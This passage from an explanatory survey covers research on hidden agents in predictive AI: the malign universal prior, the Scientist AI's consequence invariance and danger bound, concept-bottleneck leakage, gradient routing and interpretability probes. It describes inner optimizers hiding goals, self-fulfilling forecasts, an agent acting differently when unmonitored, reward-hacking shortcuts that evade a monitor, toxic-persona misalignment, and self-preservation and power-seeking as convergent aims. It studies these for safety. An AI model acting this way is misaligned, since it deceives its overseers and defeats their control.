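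Some short programs specify the physical laws of a simple universe and simulate it. Given enough time, life might evolve there, and a civilization might work out that people elsewhere make important decisions using the universal prior. It could gain influence over them by writing correct predictions of their data in some easily specified part of its own universe. A program that reads out that part would gain weight with every correct prediction. When a decision mattered enough, the civilization could change a prediction to suit its goals.

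In *Response to what does the universal prior actually look like*, Christiano retells the argument as a story about our civilization, which survives for an extremely long time and spreads through the universe. He says the story isn't particularly realistic and is meant to clear up confusion.

Such a hypothesis would have to compete with an honest theory. The honest theory also needs laws of physics, plus an address specifying which events in the universe are the data. The civilization can choose a convenient place to write, so its address may be shorter, but its hypothesis also has to specify which of many possible predictors it is targeting. The following figures are invented:

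| | Honest theory | Influence-seeking hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| Laws of physics | 400 bits | 400 bits |
| Where to read the data | 500 bits | 100 bits |
| Which predictor to target | none | 250 bits |
| Total | 900 bits | 750 bits |

The influence-seeking hypothesis starts $2^{150}$ times more probable than the honest theory here. If specifying the target took 450 bits, it would start $2^{50}$ times less probable. Nobody knows the real figures, so the argument shows only that the bit counts could make hidden agents more probable.

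Restricting access to the planning routine doesn't help against this hypothesis, because the program contains only physical laws and never calls the routine. The agents result from running the program. The penalty for bad predictions may also come too late, since the predictions are correct until the important one.

Averaging over hypotheses limits the damage. According to a comment under *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, a version of the universal prior with a limit on running time can fall behind any efficient predictor by at most that predictor's description length in bits. If the honest theory takes 900 bits and meets the time limit, the average can fall at most 900 bits behind it. But giving a probability of one in a million to something that then happens loses only about 20 bits, so 45 such errors would still be possible.

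Even one wrong prediction could be serious if people act on it long before they can check it. *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them* considers a system that predicts what a person in a sealed room will produce after thinking for a year. People who use the prediction instead of waiting won't discover an error until the year is over.

In *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* (2025), Cole Wyeth explains that he was sceptical of Christiano's argument for a different reason. He regarded the universal prior as a sound way to form beliefs. On that view, if the prior gives serious weight to living in a simulation whose owners interfere, people should too, and the interference isn't really an attack on the prior. He later changed his mind somewhat. The disagreement is partly about whether the universal prior gives such simulations more weight than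 they deserve.

Another objection, which the blogger nostalgebraist raises in *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument*, is that the civilization must understand the prior well enough to manipulate it, using less computing power than it takes to use the prior. A reply accepts that the hostile hypothesis needs a more efficient algorithm than the predictor around it, but argues that this is quite possible because algorithms for the same problem often vary greatly in efficiency.

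Limited computing power is probably the Scientist AI's best defence against an undeclared agent. Its theories can include computer code of any length, so in principle they include Christiano's simulated universes, but no real network could run one in full. A more realistic danger is a compact search procedure that finds good predictions and also takes into account how people will use them.

Bengio and colleagues (2026) rely partly on the guardrail here, since it becomes more cautious when the posterior includes a malicious agent. This works only if the theory describes the agent openly, because an agent that determines the theory's predictions could also lower the estimate of harm.

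### Training without feedback from consequences

Even with a good set of theories, the network that approximates the posterior could have a goal. Inner alignment means getting a trained network to pursue the objective its designers chose rather than another one that worked during training. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) expected this to be easier for prediction because prediction objectives are simple. But accurate prediction could itself become a goal. Bengio and colleagues point out that an AI that maximized the long-term accuracy of its predictions might try to make the world more predictable.

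The Scientist AI design tries to avoid undeclared agents through consequence invariance, the rule that training must never reward or select a network because of what happens after it gives an answer. For example, developers may not choose between saved versions of the network by comparing their accuracy in use, because that could favour a version that makes self-fulfilling forecasts. They may still record later events as data for a future training run. The rule applies only within a single run, so a company that changed its training method after customers disliked one version could still select for consequences between runs.

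Fornasiere and colleagues expect this to work because a randomly initialized network is unlikely to have a coherent goal, and the posterior it approaches during training has none. The main danger is that the network acquires a goal in between, and removing feedback about consequences removes an obvious reason for that to happen.

Bengio and colleagues define consequence invariance using shuffles. A shuffle $\sigma$ relabels possible futures while leaving the past and all prior probabilities unchanged, for instance by swapping heads and tails for coins that nobody has tossed yet. A consequence-invariant Predictor gives matching answers before and after every shuffle:

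$$Q(y \mid x) = Q(\sigma y \mid \sigma x)$$

In one example, a number starts at zero and moves up or down by one at each step. A predictor publishes the probability of an upward step, and any forecast between 0.25 and 0.75 is self-fulfilling. The predictor could therefore steer the number towards 10 by forecasting 0.7 whenever the number is below 10 and 0.3 whenever it is above 10, and all of its forecasts would still be accurate.

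The relevant shuffle swaps up and down. If the system forecasts 0.7 when the number is at −3, consequence invariance requires it to forecast 0.3 at +3. Steering towards 10 would require a forecast of 0.7 in both cases, so the invariance rules it out. Steering towards zero is still possible, because the swap doesn't move zero.

The exact posterior is consequence-invariant, but a partly trained network usually isn't, because its errors are uneven. Bengio and colleagues therefore require only that training treat a network and its shuffled counterpart alike. From a symmetrical starting point, training is then as likely to produce a network that steers towards +10 as one that steers towards −10. The requirement doesn't limit how often training produces a network that steers towards some outcome.

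That is a significant gap, because different goals can lead to the same harm. A system might resist being switched off whether its goal was for the number to reach +10 or −10. Bengio and colleagues describe aims such as self-preservation and power-seeking as nearly universal consequences of optimizing for a goal. Their case therefore also depends on dangerous networks being rare.

### The 2026 bound

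Bengio and colleagues call a Predictor dangerous if using it behind the guardrail would raise the log-odds of a specified harm by more than a chosen limit, compared with a system that never answers. The limit applies to the whole period of use. They then prove that, at every step of training,

$$P(\text{training has produced a dangerous Predictor}) \leq C_{\text{bad}} \times R_{\text{shell}}.$$

Both terms use loss bands, which are groups of Predictors with nearly the same training error. $R_{\text{shell}}$ is the largest fraction of dangerous Predictors in any band under random initialization. $C_{\text{bad}}$ is a limit on how much training can multiply the fraction of dangerous Predictors within a band. For example, if $R_{\text{shell}}$ is one in a billion and $C_{\text{bad}}$ is 1,000, the probability of a dangerous Predictor is at most one in a million.

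The proof is short. Within each band, the dangerous fraction can't exceed the product of the two terms, so an average over all bands can't exceed it either. The difficult part is showing that the product is small. The table separates what the paper proves from what it assumes or argues:

| Claim | Status |
|---|---|
| The exact posterior is consequence-invariant | Proved within the formal model |
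| The bound holds if a finite $C_{\text{bad}}$ exists | Proved |
| A finite $C_{\text{bad}}$ exists | Assumed |
| $C_{\text{bad}}$ is small | Argued from the lack of feedback about consequences |
| $R_{\text{shell}}$ is small | Argued from the coordination that serious harm requires |
| The exact posterior is safe behind the guardrail | Assumed, or to be checked for each use |

Assuming that $C_{\text{bad}}$ is finite isn't enough for a useful result. If $C_{\text{bad}}$ were a billion in the example above, the bound would only show that the probability is at most one.

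Bengio and colleagues argue that $R_{\text{shell}}$ is small because serious harm requires many coordinated mistakes. In their example, a guardrail supervising a mental-health chatbot would have to approve 100 harmful messages to each of 100 users for the harm to occur. If one Predictor in a hundred makes any particular mistake and the mistakes are independent, the fraction that makes all 10,000 is $0.01^{10000}$, or $10^{-20000}$. They present this only as an illustration and note that the theorem doesn't assume independence.

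Assuming that mistakes are independent is unreliable here because one fault can cause many of them. A Predictor that ignored slowly accumulating harm might approve all 10,000 messages. If one Predictor in a million in the band had this fault, $R_{\text{shell}}$ would be at least $10^{-6}$.

A more detailed argument in the paper's appendix treats a network's errors as a random direction in a space of $d$ dimensions, some of which matter for the harm. Suppose 1 per cent of the dimensions matter, and a network is dangerous if they contain at least 2 per cent of its squared error. In the simplest case, the fraction of dangerous networks is at most

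$$\exp\!\left[-\frac{d}{2}\left(0.02\ln\frac{0.02}{0.01}+0.98\ln\frac{0.98}{0.99}\right)\right] \approx e^{-0.00196\,d}.$$

With a million dimensions this is about $10^{-850}$, but with a thousand it is 0.14. Bengio and colleagues take the number of dimensions to be roughly the number of possible questions, which is enormous. A real network uses the same weights to answer all of them, so its errors on related questions tend to occur together, and the number of independent dimensions could be much smaller. They acknowledge that their estimate can break down if harmful errors align with the ways networks in the same band vary most easily.

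$R_{\text{shell}}$ also describes networks that nobody could study directly, because finding its value at the loss of a well-trained system would require drawing random networks until some happened to predict equally well. It isn't obvious that most of these would be safe, since they might also use planning or search to reach that accuracy.

$C_{\text{bad}}$ may be small because training has no direct signal of which networks are dangerous. Training could still favour dangerous networks indirectly, through features that correlate with danger, such as particular patterns in the gradients. Bengio and colleagues suggest testing whether such features predict proxies for danger among networks with similar loss. If they do, $C_{\text{bad}}$ might be large.

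Another suggestion is to train networks from many random starting points and search narrow loss bands for dangerous ones. Finding many would refute the claim that $R_{\text{shell}}$ is small, but finding none would be only weak evidence for it. If one network in a thousand were dangerous, a random sample of 3,000 would still have a 5 per cent chance of containing none, so such tests can't come close to confirming figures like $10^{-850}$.

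### The dilemma for an inner optimizer

An inner optimizer is a part of the network that searches for ways to achieve a goal of its own. Bengio and colleagues argue that a dangerous one must either reveal its agency in the explanations people can inspect or keep up a coordinated pattern of wrong answers. The bound is meant to show that such patterns are improbable.

The first possibility depends on the system putting the goal into words. Fornasiere and colleagues expect explicit causal reasoning to make goals "harder to hide", but they don't report a test. Requiring a probability for every source's aim could help, but it would not reveal an aim that nobody thought to ask about.

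Bengio and colleagues concede that the network could also contain beliefs that it cannot express in language. In their 2025 paper, they give the human example of a physicist who can quickly anticipate how water will flow but cannot explain the intuition. If a network stored a goal in a similar form, the goal might never appear in an explanation, and only the second half of the dilemma would protect users.

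A few well-placed errors may have little effect on the average loss, although the authors describe the second possibility as high-loss behaviour. Suppose safety questions make up 1 per cent of the training weight, spread evenly over a billion questions. If 10,000 wrong answers each added 10 bits of loss, the average loss would rise by only one millionth of a bit. Training would do little to remove such errors, so the argument would have to rely on their rarity.

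### Mistakes that behave like goals

Critics of the 2025 paper have objected that a system can behave as if it had a persistent goal wherever its world model doesn't match reality, even if it has no hidden goal and no one finds an error in its predictions.

Suppose a manufacturer uses the system to choose between two suppliers, and the system wrongly predicts that supplier B's parts will fail. The manufacturer buys only from supplier A. The forecasts about A's parts are accurate, and nobody tests the forecast about B's. The manufacturer keeps paying A year after year, much as it would if the system wanted A to succeed.

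The 2026 bound only partly covers this. The network counts as dangerous if it disagrees with the posterior about B's parts and the mistake contributes enough to the specified harm. However, the definition may miss a mistake that the posterior shares, because Bengio and colleagues measure danger using the posterior rather than the real world. They state this limitation and leave open whether the data contain enough information to identify the relevant hazards.

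Declaring every agent wouldn't reveal the problem either, because the mistaken belief is about parts. The manufacturer could discover the mistake by occasionally buying and testing a batch from B.

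## Experiments on whether labelled network parts hold only what their labels say

Agent variables are useful for auditing only if information is confined to the variables named for it. The variable for the neighbour's willingness should contain her willingness and little else, and no unnamed part of the model should also store it. Researchers have tested both conditions on neural networks with labelled parts, though the labels stand for features of pictures, topics or habits rather than agents in a world model. These cases are easier, so a network that can't confine the colour of a bird's wing to the part labelled for it is unlikely to do better with an agent's motive.

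### Networks that answer from named concepts

A concept bottleneck model has two parts. The first takes an input, such as a photograph, and assigns a value to each concept on a fixed list. The second computes an answer from those values alone. In one dataset of bird photographs, the concepts are 112 visible traits and the answer is one of 200 species. A person can read the values to see why the network gave a particular answer, or correct a wrong value and get a new answer. An auditor would want to read and correct a list of goals in the same way.

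*Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) describes three ways to train such a network. In independent training, each part learns from the true concept values. In sequential training, the second part learns from the values that the finished first part predicts. In joint training, both parts learn together, and a weight $\lambda$ sets how much concept errors count relative to answer errors.

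Leakage occurs when the concept values carry information that the concepts' names don't account for. In 2021, Mahinpei and colleagues, among others, found it in sequentially trained networks, even though the first part of such a network gets no feedback from the final answer and so isn't trained to pass on extra information. Leakage arises when the values are probabilities, which can carry more information than a yes or no.

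*If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) gives the example of a network that classifies people in pictures as male or female and stores the name of a basketball team in the value for "young". This leak doesn't lower the network's accuracy, so it is hard to notice.

### Leakage through a label

Suppose an article about a drug is unreliable if its author is selling the drug or has misread the trial. As an invented example, let each be true of half of all authors, independently. The designers declare a variable for selling but forget about misreading, and after training the "selling" variable takes these values:

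| Author is selling | Author misread the trial | Article is unreliable | Value of "selling" |
|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | no | 0.05 |
| no | yes | yes | 0.15 |
| yes | no | yes | 0.90 |
| yes | yes | yes | 0.90 |

If an auditor counts any value above 0.5 as selling, the variable is right about every author. But a value of 0.15 rather than 0.05 also shows that an author misread the trial. A network that uses this difference can classify every article correctly, while one given only who was selling would classify three in four correctly. If the auditor knows that an author isn't selling and corrects her value from 0.15 to 0, the network will probably classify her unreliable article as reliable.

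Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, measure this with mutual information. $I(a;b)$ is the number of bits that knowing $a$ provides about $b$, and $H(y)$ is the entropy of the answer $y$, also in bits. For a concept with true value $c_i$ and predicted value $\hat c_i$, the leakage score is

$$\mathrm{CTL}_i = \max\!\left(0,\; \frac{I(\hat c_i; y) - I(c_i; y)}{H(y)}\right).$$

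In the example, knowing whether the author is selling gives 38 per cent of the information about whether the article is unreliable. The leaky value gives all of it, so the score is the difference, 0.62. A similar score measures how much extra information concepts carry about each other.

Parisini and colleagues compared pairs of networks that were almost equally accurate. They replaced each network's concept values with the true ones, then compared its answers with those of a second part trained on true values from the start. A network that uses concepts only for their stated meaning should perform as well as that second part.

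| Data | Form of the values and weight $\lambda$ | Concept accuracy | Answer accuracy | Accuracy lost with true values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| artificial table | probabilities, 5 | 0.993 | 0.990 | 0.000 |
| artificial table | log-odds, 5 | 0.995 | 0.991 | 0.301 |
| simple images | log-odds, 5 | 0.993 | 0.965 | 0.000 |
| simple images | log-odds, 0.5 | 0.992 | 0.965 | 0.139 |
| images of 3D shapes | probabilities, 0.1 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.000 |
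| images of 3D shapes | probabilities, 0.01 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.674 |

Both networks in the last pair identified every concept and gave every answer correctly. When given the true concept values, one still gave every answer correctly, but the other was right only about a third of the time. The researchers chose these pairs for the contrast, so the table shows how much networks with the same accuracy scores can differ, but not how common such differences are. Across eight datasets, the correlation between the leakage score and the loss of accuracy ranged from 0.49 to 0.84.

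The most important result for agent variables concerns missing concepts. Parisini and colleagues removed a large share of the concepts from each of five datasets, then trained networks at three levels of $\lambda$, the weight given to concept accuracy. The networks with missing concepts leaked more in 14 of the 15 comparisons. Raising $\lambda$ generally reduced leakage but didn't eliminate it, and raising it too far made the answers worse.

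Designers who overlook an agent would create the same situation. If a world model has a variable for the author's aim but none for her sponsor, the sponsor's influence could end up in the author's variable. A rule that keeps tagged aims out of the answers might still block that influence, but an auditor would attribute it to the author.

Training the two parts independently and rounding every value to yes or no is the reliable remedy. It prevents this kind of leakage by construction, but it also stops the network from compensating for a missing concept. In the five datasets, the true values of the remaining concepts allowed at most 66 to 84 per cent accuracy, compared with almost 100 per cent for the full list. Rounding to yes or no suits agent variables badly because designers want them to express uncertainty. Rounding the 0.41 probability that the drug's author is selling down to 0 would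 raise the probability that the drug works from 0.59 to 0.79. Rounding to the nearest tenth would distort the result less, but each variable could still carry up to 3.5 bits, or about 70 bits across 20 variables.

A long list of variables leaves more room for leakage. *Concept Flow Models* (2026) considers meaningless concepts, which are random directions in the list of numbers that a network computes from an image. If the full list of numbers can separate the classes, a flat bottleneck of random concepts will very probably separate them too, once the number of concepts is roughly proportional to the length of the list. With that many concepts, the names restrict almost nothing. The Scientist AI design has a variable for every sentence, so a trace of five statements should constrain an answer much more than a trace of 5,000.

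### Leakage around a label

Information can also reach the answer without passing through any named variable. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) writes the second part of such a network as $f(\hat c, \psi(x))$, where $\hat c$ is the concept values and $\psi(x)$ is an unrestricted summary of the input $x$. Designers sometimes add this side channel to supply information that the list of concepts leaves out. Parisini and colleagues warn that a network may rely on the channel so heavily that it works like one with no concepts. *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) adds that the information in such channels is difficult to separate out and interpret.

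One popular design attaches a list of numbers to each concept's probability and predicts the answer from those numbers. On the bird photographs, its accuracy stayed essentially the same after researchers removed up to 90 per cent of the concepts, so that accuracy can't have depended much on what the labels said. When Parisini and colleagues gave concept accuracy more weight in training, the attached numbers came to hold more information about other concepts. Leakage in the visible probabilities fell at the same time, so an auditor who read only the probabilities would have thought the network was improving.

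A leakage score can miss a side channel entirely. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) compared four designs, three of which scored between 0.05 and 0.11 on the measure defined above. The fourth had the least measured leakage, at 0.002, because it predicts the answer from the image rather than from its concepts. The comparison used only one training run per design, but this explanation doesn't depend on the exact scores.

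The Scientist AI's direct answers, which skip the Explainer, use a side channel in this sense. A salesman's motive could shape such an answer even if the variable for that motive is perfectly accurate. A simple check is to hold every declared variable fixed and see whether the system's answers still vary with the agents' aims. If they do, information about those aims is reaching the answers without passing through the declared variables. Leakage through the declared variables is harder to check, because the leakage score requires the agents' true aims.

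### Controlling which weights an example can change

Rewarding a variable for being accurate evidently doesn't confine information to it. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, propose controlling where a network stores what it learns from each example. In ordinary training, every example changes all the network's weights slightly in the direction that reduces the error. Gradient routing blocks some of these changes. In its simplest form, the update of a weight $w$ after an example $z$ is

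$$w \leftarrow w - \eta\, m_w(z)\, \frac{\partial L(z)}{\partial w},$$

where $L(z)$ is the error on the example, $\eta$ is the step size, and the mask $m_w(z)$ is 1 if this example may change this weight and 0 if it may not. The network still uses all its weights to compute the answer. If the mask lets examples about viruses change only a designated region, the network has to store what it learns from them there, and somebody can later delete the region.

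Cloud and colleagues first tried this on handwritten digits. They trained a network to compress each image into 32 numbers and reconstruct it, routing the digits 0 to 4 to one half of the numbers and 5 to 9 to the other. To check the separation, they trained another decoder on only the half meant for 5 to 9. It reconstructed those digits well, but for 0 to 4 its output was nearly constant, so that half contained almost no information about them.

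### Absorption of unlabelled examples

Every digit in that experiment had a label, but labels in most real data are incomplete. It therefore matters whether the designated region also takes in related examples that nobody labelled. Cloud and colleagues call this absorption. In one test, they routed only the word "California" to one of the numbers that a language model passes between its layers. After training, the words most closely associated with that number included "Oregon", "Texas", "Arizona" and "Sacramento", which they had not routed.

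They suggest that the labelled examples create features in the region that are also useful for related examples. Those features would already help to predict related examples that have no label, so less error would remain for other weights to correct, and the network would be less likely to learn the same thing elsewhere.

In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) measured how much of what a model learns ends up outside the region meant to hold it. They trained models on children's stories in English and Spanish and routed the Spanish to a small region of the network. In one run, they left a fifth of the Spanish unlabelled, about 144 million tokens (words or pieces of words). After they deleted the region, the model predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model trained on only 965,000 Spanish tokens. The leakage, measured as that number's share of the unlabelled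 tokens, was about 0.7 per cent. It stayed between 0.5 and 2 per cent with up to 40 per cent of the Spanish unlabelled. Larger models leaked less, though the largest had only 64 million weights.

The explanation is less certain than the effect. Shilov and colleagues found that unlabelled Spanish mostly changed the weights in the designated region, as absorption predicts. But the other weights received updates of similar size from both languages, so update size can't fully explain why so little Spanish leaked.

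In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) didn't find the same strong separation in their exploratory tests, and they call their evidence for absorption weak. They trained models on arithmetic problems with three kinds of shortcut for getting full credit without solving the problem. An automatic monitor could recognize only one kind. When the researchers penalized the attempts it flagged, the model stopped using that kind but used another about 26 per cent of the time.

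Ward and colleagues then left the reward unchanged and routed the flagged attempts to a removable region. Before removal, the model took shortcuts in up to 38 per cent of attempts, and afterwards in almost none. This doesn't show absorption, because the recognizable shortcut still earned reward and the model never used the other two. Their smaller environments give better evidence, because in some of them the model used unrecognizable shortcuts throughout training, and removing the region still reduced them.

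### What happens after removal

Deleting a region can damage the whole network. Cloud and colleagues routed 20 words related to virology to one region of a model with 700 million weights. Immediately after they deleted the region, the model's error rose more on general text (by 1.94) than on virology texts (by 1.69). A short round of training on general text repaired most of the damage. Even after they also retrained the model on two virology examples, its error was still 0.18 higher on virology texts, but only 0.03 higher on general text.

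Relearning is a useful test of whether information is gone or only hidden. Shilov and colleagues removed biology from a model trained on Wikipedia, then retrained the model on it. Relearning took 350 steps, the same as for a model that had never seen articles on biology or the neighbouring sciences. When they instead suppressed biology after ordinary training, the model relearned it in 50 steps. The removal method needed 5 or 6 per cent more computation to reach the same quality on other subjects.

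*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) reports that the method still works in models of up to five billion weights, with a separate module for each specialist subject. The researchers also tested it with only half of the training data labelled. They measured what a model still knew about a removed subject as the share of ordinary training that would have produced the same performance. The routed model scored 0.60, while a model trained only on the unlabelled examples scored 0.85. A score of zero isn't realistic, because general text teaches something about every subject. In an earlier experiment with stories, a model that had never seen the removed topic scored 0.65. The researchers haven't confirmed that absorption explains the routed model's advantage, and they don't expect any method to separate subjects that overlap too much.

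Overlap would be a serious problem for agents. The same routine might plan people's actions and find the shortest route for a parcel, so deleting it would damage both. But a predictor needs its agent variables in normal use, so designers would delete them only to test where the agents' aims have influence.

### From topics to goals

Cloud and colleagues also routed goals. They trained a small agent on a grid of 25 squares, where it could end at a diamond or a ghost, and gave it one module for each destination. They wanted it to seek the diamond, but the training signal identified the destination only in some episodes, and the agent could see which squares were monitored. With ordinary rewards, the agent learned to avoid the ghost when monitored and to go to a nearby ghost when not.

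When an episode's destination was known, routing updated only the module for that destination. The researchers then used the diamond module alone. It did reasonably well even when only 1 per cent of destinations were monitored, and with 5 per cent monitored it matched what the other methods achieved with about 30 per cent. This is encouraging because routing separated two goals even when nobody could check which one the agent was pursuing. But the researchers knew both goals in advance and had labelled examples of each, so if the agent had also learned to avoid the walls, it would have had no module for that goal.

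The analogy is weakest for an undeclared goal, which may have no labelled examples at all. The only hope is that labelled agents create features, such as a planning routine, that the network reuses for unlabelled ones. The argument from description length supports this. However, in the experiments with the clearest figures, the unlabelled examples were of the same kind as the labelled ones, such as Spanish in both cases. A firm that pursues a market through thousands of invoices may have little in common with a labelled neighbour who waters her lawn. Ward and colleagues warn that removal fails when what the region learns from the labelled cases doesn't generalize to the others.

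### An experiment with an unlabelled agent

Researchers could test this by training a world model on a simulated town with several thousand gardens, each with a programmed resident. Some residents would want a green lawn and others a low water bill, and their beliefs about when the inspector comes would vary. The data would contain the weather, the inspections and the lawns. For nine gardens in ten, the data would also include a tag for the resident and a label for her goal. For the rest, they would mention a "valve" instead of the resident who operates it. The network would have a designated region for agent variables and would be trained to predict the next day's lawns.

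To find where the network stores the goals behind the valves, the researchers could train one small classifier on the designated region and another on the rest, much as Cloud and colleagues trained a separate decoder on half of the digit code. A powerful classifier might infer a goal from a record of past lawns, so the researchers would need to show that the goal is much easier to read from the network than from the raw data.

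They would then delete the declared variables and briefly retrain the rest of the network on weather alone, because a network that had stopped working would otherwise look like a success. Finally, they would test it on two valves with the same weather but different goals, and on what happens if the town abolishes fines.

| Where classifiers find the goal | Forecasts after deletion | Likely explanation |
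|---|---|---|
| declared variables only | no longer depend on the goal | the region absorbed the unlabelled agent |
| rest of the network only | still depend on the goal | the agent is undeclared |
| both | still depend on the goal | a working copy exists outside the region |
| both | no longer depend on the goal | the copy outside has little effect |

With a working copy outside the region, auditing would still succeed but exclusion would fail.

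To make the results easier to interpret, the researchers could include a network with the same labels but no routing, which would show whether naming the variables is enough. Some gardens should have a real valve on a fixed timetable. If a region absorbs the valve's effects too, it is holding whatever is hard to predict rather than agents. The researchers could also make the unlabelled agents gradually less like the labelled ones, from another resident to a gardening firm whose aim is visible only across hundreds of lawns.

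Networks of the size that Shilov and colleagues used would probably be large enough. If an ordinary resident's goal had effects outside the declared variables, that would be strong evidence against relying on tags, since she is about as easy a case as one could design. If the goal were found only inside those variables, that would be good news about residents, and the gardening firm would then be the more important test.

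## Inspecting trained networks for agents and plans

Most networks in use have no region set aside for agents, so finding a goal or a belief in one requires a search. Researchers have found representations of other people's beliefs, of characters and of plans in networks whose designers set aside no place for them. A network can therefore learn much of what an agent variable would hold without anyone declaring that variable. How reliably a search would find this information matters for auditing.

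### Reading a network and changing it

A neural network processes its input in layers, and each layer produces a list of numbers called activations. A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to predict some property from those numbers. For a yes-or-no property, it usually computes $\sigma(w \cdot x + b)$, where $x$ is the activations, $w$ and $b$ are fitted weights, and $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability. If the probe predicts the property correctly in new cases, the activations contain information about it.

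The network may still not use that information. Suppose a network that forecasts lawns has two activations that both rise with the neighbour's willingness to water, but it computes the forecast from the first alone. A probe can read her willingness from either. Setting the first to the value it has for a law-abiding neighbour changes the forecast, but doing the same to the second has no effect on it.

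The only way to show that a network uses a representation is a causal intervention, in which researchers change the network's activations and observe the effect on its output. They can copy activations from a run on one input into a run on another, or add a multiple of some direction, such as a probe's $w$, to the activations. The second method is called steering.

### Beliefs about milk and beer

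*Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* (Zhu, Zhang and Wang, 2024) used both methods on Mistral-7B, a small language model. In one of the stories, a barista called Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk, and a coworker replaces the oat milk with almond milk. Noor sees the swap in one version and misses it in the other. The researchers followed each story with a statement, such as "The milk pitcher contains oat milk", and trained probes to predict whether the statement was true and whether Noor believed it.

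They probed the model's attention heads, the components that move information between words. Many heads carried information about whether the statement was true. Most did no better than guessing about Noor's belief, but a group in the middle layers got it right more than 80 per cent of the time. Zhu and colleagues then steered the model with directions from the probes while it answered questions about what characters believe. The table gives the percentage of correct answers:

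| Change to the activations | Character saw the swap | Character missed it | Both versions right |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 95 | 33 | 31 |
| add a random direction | 97 | 33 | 32 |
| add "the character believes this" | 96 | 30 | 29 |
| subtract "this is true" | 84 | 49 | 41 |
| add "the character believes this and it is false" | 85 | 66 | 58 |

The direction for the character's belief alone had no more effect than a random one, although probes could decode that belief. The direction that worked combined the character's belief with the facts. A declared world model would keep these in separate variables. Some of the improvement may come from a general shift towards answering that people are mistaken, because accuracy fell by ten points when the character had seen the swap.

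*Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) explains in more detail how a larger model, Llama-3-70B, answers such questions. In the paper's stories, two people each fill a container without seeing what the other does. For example, Bob pours beer and then Carla pours coffee. According to the paper, the model marks each person, container and drink as first or second, and stores the marks for the person and the container alongside the drink. When asked about Carla's belief, it uses these marks to find the position "second drink", and then uses that position to retrieve the word "coffee".

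They tested this with a second story in which Carla comes first and pours tea. They copied activations from that story into the original at the last token before the answer. Copying activations from after layer 56 changed the answer from coffee to tea, as expected if those layers hold the answer itself. Copying from layers 34 to 52 changed it to beer, which isn't the right answer to the question in either story. This makes sense if those layers hold only the position "first drink", because the first drink in the original story is beer.

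This is strong evidence, since the researchers' account predicted an answer that would otherwise be hard to explain. They found similar mechanisms in two other models. However, they used 80 short stories with questions that the model already answered correctly, and a record of who poured what is enough to answer them. The result doesn't show that the model represents what Bob or Carla wants, just as doing well on theory of mind benchmarks doesn't show that the bookkeeping systems represent what people want.

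This mechanism would also make auditing harder. The model seems to store the parts of a belief as it reads and combine them when a question arrives, so there may be no single place in the network that holds "Carla believes it is coffee" at any point during the story. If goals work the same way, an auditor who searched only while the model was reading would find evidence for a goal but no representation of the goal itself.

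### Characters as directions

A character's traits also often correspond to directions in the activations. To find the direction for a trait such as flattery, researchers usually collect pairs of flattering and frank answers, then subtract the average activations for the frank answers from the average for the flattering ones. Adding this direction to the activations during a new conversation tends to make the model more flattering.

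*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) used a different method to study why training a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour can make it misbehave much more widely. It examined GPT-4o with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. The feature that best steered the original model towards misbehaviour was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters, and was also active on prompts that try to talk the model into playing someone else. The researchers concluded that the feature represents a type of character and named it the "toxic persona" feature.

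The autoencoder was trained on the version of GPT-4o that only predicts text. So a direction that the network apparently learned to predict what unpleasant people write could later change how the assistant behaved towards its users. This is close to the worry that a system trained to imitate human writing also picks up human drives.

The assistant's usual manner may be a character in the same sense. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) links this manner to a direction that also reflects the types of character the manner draws on, and reports that models can drift away from the assistant's end in ordinary conversation. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding that the same directions represent an emotion whether the user, a third person or the assistant has it. This would make it hard to keep other agents' aims out of the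 answers, because they would have no separate component to block. For example, weakening the direction for a customer's anger would also change how an angry assistant behaves.

*Activation Steering with Jungian Cognitive Functions* (2026) cites work by Frising and Balcells in which directions for personality traits worked well as probes but steered models only weakly. Steering effects also vary from prompt to prompt and can overshoot, according to *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector* (2026). Strong steering can turn a model's answers into nonsense, which shows little about what the direction represents. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) therefore accepts only strengths that leave at most 10 per cent of answers incoherent. It also tests the effects of strengthening a feature in well-behaved models and weakening it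 in misaligned ones.

### Plans in a network with no planner

Sokoban is a puzzle in which a player pushes boxes onto targets in a small walled grid. Boxes can't be pulled, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable. Programs that play it well usually contain a model of the game and a search procedure. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies a network that has neither and learned to play from rewards over 250 million moves.

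They guessed that such a network might plan one square at a time. For each of the 64 squares, a probe predicted whether the player would step onto it again and from which direction. A second probe did the same for the next push of a box off that square. Each probe had only 160 weights and took as input the 32 activations from its square, so it could hardly have solved the puzzle by itself. The probes did far better than similar probes given the board instead of the activations.

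Together, the predictions for all the squares look like a plan, with connected arrows that lead from boxes to targets. The plan changes as the network computes. In some levels, an obvious but impossible route appears first, then a longer one that works replaces it. Routes grow forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets at the same time. When Bush and colleagues made the player stand still for five steps, the plan became more accurate.

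To test whether the network follows these plans, the researchers built levels with a short route, which the player normally takes, and a long one. They added the probe's direction for "never" to the squares along the short route, and the direction for the first move of the long route to the square where that route begins. They counted a success only if the player then solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they repeated the test with random directions of similar size.

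| Layer changed | Player's route, probe directions | Player's route, random directions | Box's route, probe directions | Box's route, random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 34% | 56% | 32% |
| 2 | 90% | 30% | 73% | 31% |
| 3 | 99% | 28% | 81% | 4% |

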